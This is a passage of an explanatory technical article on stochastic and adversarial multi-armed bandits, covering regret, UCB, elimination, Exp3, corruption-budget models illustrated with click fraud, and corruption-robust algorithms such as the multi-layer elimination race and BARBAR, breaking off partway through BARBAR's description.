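# Stochastic bandits with adversarial corruptions and best-of-both-worlds online learning

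## Multi-armed bandits, regret and the two classical kinds of feedback

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among several options and finds out only about the one it picks. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines does not know which pays best and can find out only by playing them. Thompson raised the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while evidence is still coming in. Today the most common uses are online, in choosing ads, headlines and search results.

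Theorists have mostly studied the problem under one of two opposite assumptions about the payoffs. In the stochastic regime, each option's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. In the adversarial regime, they may be any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm. Each regime has its own algorithms and best achievable rate of loss. Real feedback often fits neither assumption, because most of it is regular but some is faulty or planted. Two lines of research that developed in the 2010s build directly on the classical results to address this. One studies stochastic bandits in which an adversary corrupts part of the feedback. The other looks for "best of both worlds" algorithms, which come close to the best rate in either regime without prior knowledge of which one holds.

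### Choosing an ad, with and without hindsight

Suppose a website has K ads, expects T visitors and shows each visitor one ad. If the visitor clicks, the advertiser pays the site a fee between 0 and 1; otherwise the site earns nothing. Each ad is called an *arm*, each visitor a *round* and the fee the *reward*. The site sees whether the visitor clicked on the ad shown, but not whether they would have clicked on another. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the stochastic form of this example, in which each ad has a fixed click probability.

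An investor who puts one dollar into one of K stocks every morning has an easier task, because the price changes of all K stocks are public by evening. This is the *experts problem*, in which the learner earns the payoff of one option but sees the payoffs of all of them (K then counts the experts). An investor who has held the wrong stock for a month still has a month of data on the right one. The website, by contrast, must sometimes show an ad that looks inferior, probably losing some income, to learn more about it. The bandit is the simplest setting in which gathering data and earning reward compete, which is why *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) starts its treatment of interactive learning there.

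Much of the literature counts losses instead of rewards, a loss being 1 minus the reward. Nothing of substance depends on the choice.

### Regret and pseudo-regret

Total reward is a poor measure of a learner because some collections of ads are better than others. The usual measure is *regret*, the total reward of the best single arm in hindsight over all T rounds minus the learner's total. In the stochastic regime, each arm i also has a *gap* Δ_i, the amount by which its mean reward falls below that of the best arm. If the best ad earns 0.5 per showing on average and another earns 0.4, the second ad has a gap of 0.1, and the site loses 0.1 in expected reward each time it shows that ad.

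Regret is a random quantity, so theorems usually bound an average of it, and two averages are in use. Write G_i for the total reward of arm i and G for the learner's total. Then

expected regret = E[ max_i (G_i − G) ]

pseudo-regret = max_i E[ G_i − G ]

Expected regret compares the learner with whichever arm turned out best in each run. Pseudo-regret compares it with one arm fixed in advance, so it is never larger than expected regret. For example, if two arms are both fair coins, every learner has zero pseudo-regret because no choice matters. Over 10,000 rounds, however, its expected regret is about 28, because it is compared with whichever coin happened to come up heads more often. Such fluctuations are of order √T over T rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, therefore use pseudo-regret for stochastic bandits,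 where it can be far smaller. In that setting, it equals the sum over arms of Δ_i times the expected number of plays of arm i, so bounding it only requires bounding the expected number of plays of each worse arm.

Regret can also be negative, because it compares the learner with the best single arm, while the learner is free to switch. In an example with twelve rounds and two arms, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in rounds 1 to 4 and 0 afterwards, while arm 2 gives 0 in rounds 1 to 4 and 1 in each of rounds 5 to 12. The arms total 4 and 8, so regret is measured against 8. A learner who plays arm 1 for five rounds, notices that its rewards have stopped and moves to arm 2 collects 4 + 7 = 11, a regret of −3. A learner who misses the change and stays with arm 1 collects 4, a regret of +4. If a learner misses the change one time in ten, its regret averages 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 4 = −2.3, which looks excellent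 even though one run in ten has a regret of +4.

Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, offset rare large regret with frequent negative regret in this way when they analyse their algorithm. They also construct an opponent who prevents the offsetting. The example can show how if it is extended to 12,000 rounds, with the change after round 4,000, and the opponent sees the learner's choices. The learner tries arm 2 in round 4,002, and the opponent then sets that arm to 0 for all remaining rounds. The learner ends with 4,001, against 4,000 for arm 1 and 2 for arm 2, so its regret is −1. In the one run in ten where it misses the change, its regret is still 4,000. Expected regret is now about 399. Pseudo-regret is −0.9, because neither arm, fixed in advance, beats the learner on average. Arm 2 averages only about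 802, since it collects 8,000 only in the rare runs where the opponent leaves it on. Pseudo-regret can therefore be near zero even when the learner has a one-in-ten chance of a regret of 4,000.

An *adaptive* opponent reacts to the learner's past choices, while an *oblivious* one fixes the whole reward sequence beforehand. If the opponent is oblivious, a pseudo-regret bound that holds for every reward sequence also bounds expected regret, but this need not be true if the opponent is adaptive. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that regret itself is hard to interpret against an adaptive opponent, because the opponent would have assigned different rewards had the learner played a single arm throughout.

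### Random rewards: elimination and UCB

Suppose the learner has played an arm n times and averaged the rewards. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent bounded draws strays from its mean, puts the true mean within

r = √(2 log T / n)

of that average, except with probability at most 2/T⁴ (logarithms here are natural). With T = 1,000,000 the radius r is 0.53 after 100 plays and 0.05 after 10,000. The band of width r on either side of the average is a *confidence interval*. Added up over all arms and all possible numbers of plays, the chance that any interval ever misses its target is at most 2/T². Regret cannot exceed T, so such a failure adds at most 2/T to the average, and the rest of the argument can take every interval to be right.

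Active arm elimination, which Slivkins calls Successive Elimination, uses these intervals to decide which arms to keep playing. The learner plays the active arms in turn and removes an arm once its interval lies entirely below another arm's. The best arm always remains active because its interval contains the highest mean.

How long does a worse arm i last? Suppose that it and the best arm have n plays each and are both still active, so that their intervals overlap. The top of arm i's interval lies at most 2r above its true mean: the average may be r too high, and the interval reaches r further. The bottom of the best arm's interval lies at most 2r below its true mean for the same reason. Overlap is possible only if

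Δ_i ≤ 4r = 4√(2 log T / n), that is, n ≤ 32 log T / Δ_i².

So the learner plays arm i at most on the order of log T / Δ_i² times. Each play adds Δ_i to the pseudo-regret, so the arm contributes at most order log T / Δ_i, and the total is at most of order the sum of log T / Δ_i over the worse arms. If an arm's gap is halved, the learner needs four times as many plays to detect that the arm is worse, but each play adds half as much pseudo-regret, so the bound on the arm's contribution doubles.

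UCB (*upper confidence bound*) needs no list. In every round the learner plays the arm whose interval has the highest top. An arm can have a high top because its average is high, in which case it is probably worth playing, or because it has had few plays, in which case it is worth exploring. The number of plays is even easier to bound than for elimination. If the learner picks arm i, the top of its interval is at least as high as the top of the best arm's interval, which is at least the best mean. The top of arm i's interval is also at most 2r above arm i's mean. Hence Δ_i ≤ 2r, and the number of plays n is at most about 8 log T / Δ_i², a quarter of the figure for elimination.

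Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the logarithm is unavoidable, because any algorithm that does reasonably well on every stochastic problem must keep returning to each worse arm. For 0-or-1 rewards with means near one half, the least possible regret is about log T / (2Δ_i) per worse arm in the long run. A bound of order log T / Δ_i becomes useless as the gap shrinks towards zero, but playing an arm with a tiny gap adds little regret. Arms with gaps below some ε add at most εT in total, and the others add at most about K log T / ε. Choosing ε to balance the two gives a regret bound of order √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are.

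All of this assumes that rewards are drawn independently from fixed distributions. An elimination algorithm can permanently discard the best arm because of a few false rewards early on.

### Arbitrary rewards: Exp3

Elimination and UCB are deterministic (given a fixed way of breaking ties), so an opponent who knows the algorithm can predict its next move and choose losses against it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the following construction. When the learner is about to play arm 1, the opponent assigns a loss of 0 to arm 2 and 1 to every other arm. When the learner is about to play any other arm, the opponent assigns a loss of 0 to arm 1 and 1 to all the rest. The learner loses 1 in every round, for a total of T. The losses of arms 1 and 2 sum to T, so one of them loses at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2.

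The remedy is to draw the arm at random. Exp3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) keeps a probability p_i for each arm. In each round the learner draws an arm from these probabilities and sees its loss. It then uses *importance weighting* to estimate the losses of all K arms from this one observation. The estimate for the played arm is its observed loss divided by the probability of playing it, and the estimate for every other arm is 0. For example, if an arm has probability 0.2 and its loss this round is 0.6, the estimate is 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.6. Finally, the learner adds the estimates to running totals L_i and sets each p_i for the next round in proportion to exp(−η L_i), where η is a learning rate. The probabilities of arms with large estimated losses shrink quickly but never reach zero.

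The proof bounds pseudo-regret by the sum of two terms. The first comes from starting with equal probabilities and is at most log K / η over the whole game. The second comes from the noise in the loss estimates and is at most η/2 times their second moment in each round. Losses are at most 1, so if arm i is drawn, its estimate is at most 1/p_i, and the square of the estimate weighted by p_i is also at most 1/p_i. Arm i is drawn with probability p_i, so the average over the draw is at most the sum of p_i × 1/p_i, which is K. Pseudo-regret is therefore at most log K / η + ηKT/2, and the best choice of η gives √(2KT log K). In the experts problem, the learner sees every arm's loss instead of just one and doesn't need to divide by p_i, so the factor K disappears and exponential weights (there called Hedge) give order √(T log K).

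Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm in 2009 with an algorithm named INF, which uses a different weighting function, so the adversarial rate is √(KT). No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, because Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a lower bound of √(KT)/20. Their proof uses random rewards rather than an adversary. All arms are coins with the same bias except one, which is better by about √(K/T). Some arm gets at most T/K plays, too few to tell whether it is the good one. The worst adversarial reward sequence therefore gives a good algorithm regret of no higher order than random coins with very small gaps do.

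Exp3's guarantee bounds its expected regret, but its actual regret varies widely between runs. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, give an example with two arms. In the first half, arm 1 has a constant loss of at most 1/2 and arm 2 has none. In the second half, arm 1 has no loss and arm 2 has a loss of 1 every round, so arm 1 is better overall. During the first half, the probability of playing arm 1 shrinks towards order 1/T, so drawing it once or twice late in that half adds order T to its estimated loss. If that happens, the second half is too short for arm 2's estimated loss to catch up, and the learner may never play arm 1 again. They prove that, for both Exp3 and INF, regret is at least T/4 with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. Expected regret stays small because in other runs the learner follows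 the change and has a lower total loss than either arm, as in the twelve-round example. *Bias no more* (2020) calls Exp3 "a clearly undesirable choice in practice" for this reason.

A variant, Exp3.P, works with rewards and adds a bonus β/p_i to every arm's estimate in every round. The bonus is largest for the arms the learner is least likely to play, and it raises their chance of being played again. It also biases the estimates upwards, but regret is then at most 5.15√(KT log(K/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, for any δ fixed in advance, even against adaptive opponents. The algorithm is still used as a building block, for instance in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026).

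### The two rates side by side

Take ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.1, and drop all constants.

| Rounds T | Stochastic rate, sum of log T / Δ_i | Adversarial rate, √(KT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 830 | 320 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,240 | 3,160 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,660 | 31,600 |

The two columns cross a little after 100,000 rounds, but the crossing point depends heavily on the constants. At a million rounds, the elimination bound derived above, with its factor of 32, is 39,800, while Exp3's bound of √(2KT log K) is 6,790 and the Lai–Robbins lower bound is near 620. The constants do not affect the relative growth. With a hundred times as many rounds, the stochastic figure increases by a third and the adversarial one by a factor of ten.

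A website that knew its clicks were independent draws would use UCB, and one that knew it faced an opponent would use Exp3 or a related algorithm. Usually it knows neither, because visitors' tastes may drift or a competitor may pay for fake clicks. If it wrongly assumes independent draws and uses UCB, an opponent can force a regret of 500,000 in a million rounds. UCB can also do badly without an opponent who tracks every move. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, tested UCB1 (the standard form of UCB) and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is best given the data so far, in an environment where the differences between arms stayed fixed while the payoffs moved. Both had almost linear regret.

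Wrongly assuming that the clicks are adversarial does less harm than wrongly assuming that they are stochastic, and over a short run it may do none. Over a hundred million visitors, however, it gives a regret bound about nineteen times larger than the stochastic one. Researchers therefore want a single algorithm with both guarantees. Neither classical setting fits the intermediate case well. If 1 percent of the clicks are fake, the stochastic bounds no longer apply, and the adversarial bound does not improve even though the other 99 percent are genuine.

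## The corruption budget and other models between random and hostile feedback

A theorem about partly fake clicks must limit the faking, because if an adversary can change every reward as much as it likes, the problem is simply adversarial. Researchers have proposed several limits, which differ mainly in how much damage the adversary can do early on, while the learner still has little data. Most later work on corrupted bandits builds on the model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which limits the total size of the changes but not when they occur.

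The main example of such corruption is click fraud. A firm runs a bot that repeatedly makes searches that bring up a competitor's ad, but the bot never clicks on it. The ad then seems to have a low click rate, so the site shows it less often. Fake reviews can similarly mislead a platform that recommends restaurants. The corruption need not be malicious. For example, building work next door can make a restaurant less attractive for a while. In all these cases, most of the feedback follows a fixed pattern, and the small remainder may follow any pattern.

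### The protocol and the budget

The original rewards follow the stochastic regime, and each round has four steps:

1. The learner chooses a probability for each arm.
2. Each arm produces a random reward from its distribution.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may replace the reward of any arm with another value between 0 and 1.
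4. The learner draws an arm from its probabilities and sees the reward of that arm, with the adversary's change if there was one.

Write r_t(i) for the original reward of arm i in round t and r̃_t(i) for the reward after the adversary's move. The *corruption budget* C is a cap on the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm:

Σ_t max_i |r̃_t(i) − r_t(i)| ≤ C.

If the adversary changes the rewards of three ads by 0.2, 0.5 and 0 in some round, that round uses 0.5 of its budget, the largest of the three changes. The budget limits the sum of these amounts over all rounds, not the number of changes. Lowering a reward by 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds uses 100 units, as does lowering a reward from 1 to 0 in each of 100 rounds.

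The adversary in this protocol is *weak*, meaning that it commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm. It therefore uses some of its budget on rewards the learner never sees. Suppose the learner shows a certain ad in one round out of ten, at random. To falsify every reward the learner sees from that ad, the adversary must change the ad's reward in all ten rounds. Randomness therefore increases the budget needed to fool the learner. A strong adversary, covered in a later section, waits for the draw and can save its budget for rewards the learner will see.

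Later papers changed the definition of C slightly. Lykouris and colleagues (2018) require the cap to hold in every possible run. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) lets C vary from run to run, and its bounds depend on the amount of corruption that actually occurred. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) compares only the expected losses before and after the changes, which can give a much smaller figure. If an arm is a fair coin and the adversary reverses every outcome, C grows by 1 per round under the 2018 definition but by 0 under Ito's, because the expected loss is still one half. A theorem that uses Ito's definition therefore covers more environments for the same value of C.

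### A cheap attack on elimination

Suppose two ads have click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the fee is 1 per click, and there are T = 1,000,000 visitors, so log T is about 13.8. The learner uses active arm elimination with a width of √(log T / n) after showing each ad n times, which is somewhat narrower than in the previous section. It discards an ad once its average is more than 2√(log T / n) below the other's.

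Without an attack, the averages differ by about 0.2. The learner discards the worse ad once this gap exceeds 2√(13.8/n), which happens at about n = 1,382 showings of each ad. By then it has lost 0.2 × 1,382, or about 276 units of expected reward, and it loses nothing more after that.

Now suppose that an adversary sets the reward of the better ad to 0 every time the learner is about to show it. The average of the better ad is then 0, and the average of the worse one stays near 0.4. The learner discards the better ad when

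0.4 > 2√(13.8/n), that is, n > 4 × 13.8 / 0.4² ≈ 345.

So the algorithm drops the better ad after 346 showings, around round 692. About 40 percent of the visitors who saw it would not have clicked anyway, so the adversary had to change only about 0.6 × 346 ≈ 208 rewards. The exact number varies with the random clicks, but a budget of 300 is enough in nearly every run.

The learner shows only the worse ad to the remaining 999,308 visitors, at an expected loss of 0.2 each. Including the 346 times it showed that ad earlier, its regret is about 199,930. By changing about one reward in 4,800, the adversary raised the regret from 276 to nearly 200,000.

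The attack also needs less corruption per unit of regret as the run gets longer, because it uses about 15 log T units of corruption and causes a regret of about 0.2 T. With a hundred million visitors, the corruption rises only to about 276 units, while the regret rises to 20 million. Lykouris and colleagues observe more generally that corrupting on the order of log T early steps is enough to make elimination discard the best arm.

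The adversary can do this without observing anything, because the order of showings is fixed in advance. It can also use less corruption by raising the worse ad's rewards to 1 as well. The averages then differ by 1, and the learner discards the better ad after 56 showings of each. The adversary changes the reward by 0.6 on average in each of these 112 showings, so the total corruption is about 67 units.

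UCB is no safer. Suppose it uses the same interval width and the adversary sets only the better ad's rewards to zero. After 87 zeros, the top of the better ad's interval is √(13.8/87), just under 0.4. The top of the worse ad's interval is almost always at least its true mean of 0.4, so the learner stops showing the better ad. This attack uses about 52 units of corruption.

### Regret on clean or corrupted rewards

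When an adversary changes rewards, regret can be computed from the original rewards (the *clean benchmark*) or the changed ones (the *corrupted benchmark*). Lykouris and colleagues state their main results for corrupted rewards, while Gupta and colleagues use clean pseudo-regret.

The two can never be far apart if C is small. Let i_t be the arm the learner plays in round t, and compare the learner with some fixed arm i. On corrupted rewards its shortfall is the sum of r̃_t(i) − r̃_t(i_t), and on clean rewards it is the sum of r_t(i) − r_t(i_t). Subtracting the clean shortfall from the corrupted one gives

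Σ_t [r̃_t(i) − r_t(i)] − Σ_t [r̃_t(i_t) − r_t(i_t)].

The left-hand sum is the total change to arm i, and the right-hand sum is the total change to the arms the learner played. Each lies between −C and C, so the shortfalls differ by at most 2C. This holds for every arm i, so it also holds for the largest shortfall, which is the regret.

Clean and corrupted regret can differ by exactly 2C. Suppose two arms always pay 0.5, and for 100 rounds the adversary raises arm 1 to 1 and lowers arm 2 to 0. The corruption is 0.5 per round, so C is 50. A learner that always plays arm 2 has a clean regret of 0 and a corrupted regret of 100. In the attack on elimination, by contrast, the two regrets are equal. The adversary zeroes the better ad only in rounds when the learner shows it, so the learner's total reward and that of the ad it is compared with both fall by 208 units.

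The appropriate benchmark depends on what the adversary has changed. Ito recommends the clean benchmark if only the learner's observations are false and the corrupted one if the outcomes themselves have changed. A fake review changes what the platform believes about a restaurant but not the next customer's meal, so the clean benchmark fits. Building noise does spoil the meal, and the platform was right to send people elsewhere while it lasted, so the corrupted benchmark fits. When a bot makes the search, there is no customer, so neither a click nor the lack of one should count. Gupta and colleagues therefore also consider regret over the uncorrupted rounds alone, which they regard as the natural measure for click fraud and fake reviews.

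The choice of benchmark affects how good a guarantee looks. Exp3's bound holds for every sequence of rewards, including corrupted ones. With two arms and a million rounds, its pseudo-regret on the corrupted benchmark is at most √(2KT log K) ≈ 1,665, whatever the corruption budget C. On the clean benchmark the bound becomes 1,665 + 2C. For a budget of 300 that is 2,265, so Exp3 withstands any attack of about the size that made elimination fail. For a budget of 100,000, the clean bound guarantees nothing, because it exceeds 200,000, the regret of showing every visitor the worse ad.

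Bounds on clean and corrupted regret cannot be compared directly, because converting a bound from one to the other adds 2C. If the bound already contains a term of order C, this changes only the constant. But a bound on corrupted regret that grows with √C becomes a bound on clean regret that grows linearly with C, since the added 2C is the larger term when C is large. Ito makes this comparison for the experts problem, where his bound on corrupted regret has a √C term and an earlier bound on clean regret has a term linear in C.

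### Limits per arm and limits on the rate

Lykouris and colleagues also give a version with a separate budget for each arm. The budget C(i) caps the total change to arm i's rewards, the sum over rounds of |r̃_t(i) − r_t(i)|. Suppose a site has ten ads and an adversary sets each ad's reward to zero for 100 rounds in turn, changing it by up to 1 per round. This stays within a cap of 100 on every arm but can exceed a single budget of 100, because the total can reach 1,000. In their refined bound, the regret from a worse arm depends on the larger of its own corruption and the best arm's corruption. The bound must include the best arm's corruption because the attack on elimination changes only that arm's rewards.

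A budget that stays fixed as T grows describes steady fraud poorly. If one visitor in a hundred is a bot, the number of bots grows with the number of visitors. Gupta and colleagues consider a model in which the adversary controls each round independently with a fixed probability η. With η = 0.01, it controls about 10,000 rounds in a million, far more than a budget of 300 allows. But it cannot choose which rounds it controls, and it gets only about seven of the first 692, so the attack on elimination is practically impossible. The better ad still looks clearly better, since at worst its apparent click rate falls from 0.6 to 0.594 while the worse ad's rises from 0.4 to 0.406.

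If the bots also follow the same rule throughout, their clicks and the genuine ones together form a fixed distribution, so the learner faces an ordinary stochastic problem with slightly shifted means. The learner needs no protection from the bots on the corrupted benchmark, but it may need some on the clean benchmark, because bots can reverse the order of two ads whose gap is very small.

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) requires that at most a fraction ε of the rewards so far from each arm be false at any time, but lets the false rewards take any value. The adversary is strong because it sees the learner's choice before acting. With ε = 0.01, it cannot falsify any of the first 99 rewards from an arm. After 1,000 genuine rewards from that arm, it can falsify ten in a row, which would almost never happen if each round were corrupted independently with probability 0.01.

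Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, limit the number of changed rewards in proportion to the gaps. In their *moderately contaminated* stochastic regime, the adversary may change at most tΔ_i/4 of the rewards of a worse arm i up to round t, and at most tΔ/4 of the rewards of the best arm, where Δ is the smallest gap. Since each change is at most 1, the adversary can raise arm i's average over all rounds by at most Δ_i/4 and lower the best arm's by at most Δ/4, which leaves at least half of the gap. It must also choose which rewards to change before the game starts, whereas the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues can react to the learner.

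This limit counts all rounds, including rounds when the learner plays another arm. In the example with two ads, it allows 50,000 changes to each ad's rewards in a million rounds. If the learner shows one ad only 1,000 times and the adversary can predict when, every reward the learner sees from that ad may be false. The limit on the fraction of false rewards per arm prevents this.

The table shows how many of the better ad's rewards an adversary may change under each limit when the ads have click rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The attack on elimination needs about 208 such changes in the first 692 rounds.

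| Limit on the adversary | First 692 rounds | One million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of C = 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Control of each round with probability 0.01 | about 7 | about 10,000 |
| At most 1 percent of the rewards from each ad | 3 | up to 10,000 |
| Moderate contamination, applied from the first round | 34 | 50,000 |

Only the corruption budget permits the attack, even though it allows by far the fewest changes over the whole game. Gupta and colleagues criticise moderate contamination because it rules out nearly all corruption early in learning, which is when a fraudster who knows that a site is testing a new ad would strike. The budget is less suited to sustained fraud. If the fraud goes on at a constant rate, C grows in proportion to T, and so does any bound with a term of order C.

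### Environments with a gap but no fixed distributions

In some environments, the rewards look nothing like independent draws, yet one arm is clearly best. Two models describe such environments without assuming an original reward that an adversary changes.

In the *adversarial regime with a gap*, also due to Seldin and Slivkins, the rewards may be any sequence fixed in advance, provided that from some round τ onwards, one arm's average reward over all rounds so far exceeds every other arm's by at least a fixed amount. The learner does not know τ. For example, suppose arm 1's rewards repeat 1, 1, 0 while arm 2's repeat 0, 0, 1. Arm 1's average is ahead by at least 1/3 after every round, so the condition holds from the first round. Turning independent draws into this pattern takes corruption proportional to T, which exceeds any fixed corruption budget when T is large.

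The regime also covers the corrupted rewards from the attack on elimination. The better ad falls behind at first, but it catches up by about round 1,040 and leads by at least 0.1 per round from about round 2,080 onwards. The regime excludes cases where the lead keeps switching between arms, for instance if arm 1 is better for 1,000 rounds, arm 2 for the next 2,000, arm 1 for the next 4,000 and so on.

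Wei and Luo (2018), in *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits*, use a condition on each round instead of on the running average. In every round, the same arm must have an expected loss at least a fixed Δ lower than every other arm's. The losses need not be independent or come from the same distribution each time. Zimmert and Seldin call this setting the *stochastically constrained adversary*, but their version requires the expected difference between any two arms' losses to be the same in every round. The means may still change, and may even depend on the learner's earlier actions. An ad that leads by 0.2 on weekdays and 0.3 at weekends satisfies Wei and Luo's condition but not Zimmert and Seldin's.

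Both versions allow a site where the two ads have click rates of 0.6 and 0.4 on weekdays and 0.3 and 0.1 at weekends. The gap is always 0.2, so each showing of the worse ad adds the same regret as in the stochastic regime. A corruption budget would have to count the weekends as corruption of at least 0.3 per round for two days in seven, or about 86,000 in a million rounds. However, both versions rule out even a single round in which the worse ad has the higher expected reward, while a budget of 1 can allow such a round. They also rule out the pattern of 1, 1, 0 against 0, 0, 1, since arm 2 is better in every third round.

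Moving means are a problem for algorithms that compare averages. If a learner happens to show the worse ad mostly on weekdays and the better one mostly at weekends, the worse ad's observed average is near 0.4 and the better ad's is near 0.3, so the learner prefers the wrong ad. Zimmert and Seldin found almost linear regret for UCB1 and Thompson sampling in an environment of this kind.

A guarantee for one of these models may not carry over to another. Seldin and Slivkins proved that the regret of their algorithm EXP3++, a version of Exp3 with extra exploration to detect gaps, grows only as a power of log T under moderate contamination and in the adversarial regime with a gap. In *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, Seldin and Lugosi (2017) changed how the algorithm estimates gaps and improved its bound for the stochastic regime from order (log T)³ to (log T)².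 However, the new version has only the worst-case guarantee, of order √(KT log K), in both intermediate regimes.

Zimmert and Seldin later unified the corruption budget and the stochastically constrained adversary under one condition, the self-bounding constraint, which also covers a mixture of the two. An example of such a mixture is a site whose click rates change between weekdays and weekends while bots falsify some of the clicks. They could not extend their logarithmic bound to the two regimes of Seldin and Slivkins, because those regimes define gaps by running totals and the proof needs a gap in each round.

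## Eliminating bad arms when the amount of corruption is unknown

The attack on elimination works because a confidence interval of width √(log T / n) allows for random error but not for false rewards. If an upper bound C on the corruption is known, the learner can widen its intervals to allow for both. Getting similar protection is harder when C is unknown.

### Wider intervals for a known budget

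After n plays of an arm, false rewards can have changed the arm's total by at most C, and so its average by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues add this amount to the width:

width = √(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean then stays within this width of its observed average, so the learner never discards the best arm. It discards a worse arm i once both parts of the width are small compared with Δ_i. This takes order log(KT/δ)/Δ_i² plays for the random part and order C/Δ_i for the corruption part. Each play of arm i adds Δ_i to the regret, so the arm contributes order log(KT/δ)/Δ_i + C in total.

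In the earlier example of two ads with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and a million visitors, setting C = 300 increases the width from √(13.8/n) to √(13.8/n) + 300/n. Even if the adversary uses all 300 units against the better ad, the learner discards the worse one after showing each ad about 7,780 times. Its regret is about 1,560, whereas the unprotected learner's regret was nearly 200,000 with the same corruption budget.

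The learner pays for this protection even if nobody attacks. When all clicks are genuine, the averages differ by 0.2, and the learner discards the worse ad when

0.2 > 2(√(13.8/n) + 300/n), that is, n > 5,840.

Its regret is then about 1,168, compared with 276 for ordinary elimination. The regret grows if the site allows for more corruption. If it allows for C = 100,000, the extra width is still 0.2 after 500,000 showings of each ad, so the learner never discards an ad and its regret reaches 100,000. If the site allows for less corruption than actually occurs, the guarantee no longer holds.

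### A race between fast and slow layers

To avoid extra regret from guarding against corruption that never happens, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the arm-elimination algorithm. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy keeps its own averages, play counts and list of active arms, and learns only from the rounds in which it is used. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals.

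The weak adversary must commit to its changes before the learner draws a copy, so it cannot target the slow copy. Each change reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C, so the expected total corruption there is at most C × 1/C = 1 unit. Lykouris and colleagues prove that this total is at most ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability at least 1 − δ, or about 10 units for δ = 0.001, even if the adversary adapts to earlier rounds. The slow copy's confidence intervals therefore need extra width of order log(KT/δ)/n, however large C is.

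Corruption may still cause the fast copy to discard the best arm. So whenever the slow copy discards an arm, the learner removes that arm from the fast copy too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays any arm that is still active in the slow copy. With two ads, if the fast copy wrongly discards the better ad, it shows the worse one until the slow copy discards it, and from then on both copies show the better ad. Without corruption, each copy adds regret of order log(KT/δ)/Δ_i per arm.

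This version still uses C to set the probability of the slow copy. The full algorithm, the *multi-layer active arm elimination race*, replaces the two copies with about log₂ T layers. The learner uses layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ and adds the small leftover probability to layer 1. When a layer discards an arm, the learner also removes it from all faster layers. For any C, each layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most one unit of corruption on average.

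With a million visitors, there are about 20 layers. Suppose C is 100 and each layer uses a width of √(13.8/n) + 13.8/n. On clean data, a layer discards the worse ad after showing each ad about 1,646 times, which takes about 3,293 of its own rounds.

| Layer | Share of rounds | Expected corruption received, at most | Round by which it discards the worse ad, if not fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50 | 6,600 |
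| 2 | 1/4 | 25 | 13,200 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 6.3 | 52,700 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1.6 | 211,000 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 0.8 | 421,000 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 0.4 | 843,000 |

Layer 7 is the fastest layer the analysis can rely on. Suppose layers 1 to 6 have all discarded the better ad. The learner then shows the worse ad to nearly every visitor until about round 421,000, when layer 7 discards it and the learner removes it from the faster layers too. This empties those layers, so the learner switches to the better ad. It has lost about 84,000 units by then and loses very little afterwards.

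The proof has to allow for this case, although a budget of 100 is too small to cause it with these two ads. To fool layer 1, the adversary must falsify about 103 showings of each ad in that layer. It does not know which layer the learner will use, so it has to attack about twice as many rounds, which uses nearly 250 units of its budget. If no layer is fooled, the regret is about 3,000, eleven times that of ordinary elimination, because each layer must identify the worse ad separately.

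For the general problem, Lykouris and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most of order

Σ_i [K C log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ_i × log(KT/δ), summed over the worse arms.

The factor KC/Δ_i comes from the wait for a slow layer to discard arm i. To discard the arm, a sufficiently slow layer must play it on the order of log(KT/δ)/Δ_i² times. The learner uses that layer about once in C rounds, and the layer plays arm i in as few as one in K of those rounds. Discarding the arm can therefore take about KC log(KT/δ)/Δ_i² rounds, and faster layers with corrupted estimates may play it in nearly all of them. Each play adds Δ_i to the regret, so the total can reach about KC log(KT/δ)/Δ_i. The high-probability version of the bound has one more logarithm because the wait for the slow layer is random.

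The bound applies to the regret of individual runs, so it is stronger than a bound on pseudo-regret. However, the corruption term soon becomes too large to be useful. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, KC/Δ is 100C for each suboptimal arm, before including logarithmic factors.

### BARBAR: no permanent elimination

In the multi-layer race, a layer that wrongly eliminates a good arm cannot recover by itself. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem with BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), which keeps every arm, plays those that seem bad less often, and re-estimates all of them from fresh data.

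The algorithm works in epochs. It starts with an estimated gap D_i = 1 for every arm, and epoch m has three steps:

1. The learner allots n_i = λ/D_i² plays to each arm i, where λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂ T / δ). The epoch length N_m is the sum of these allotments.
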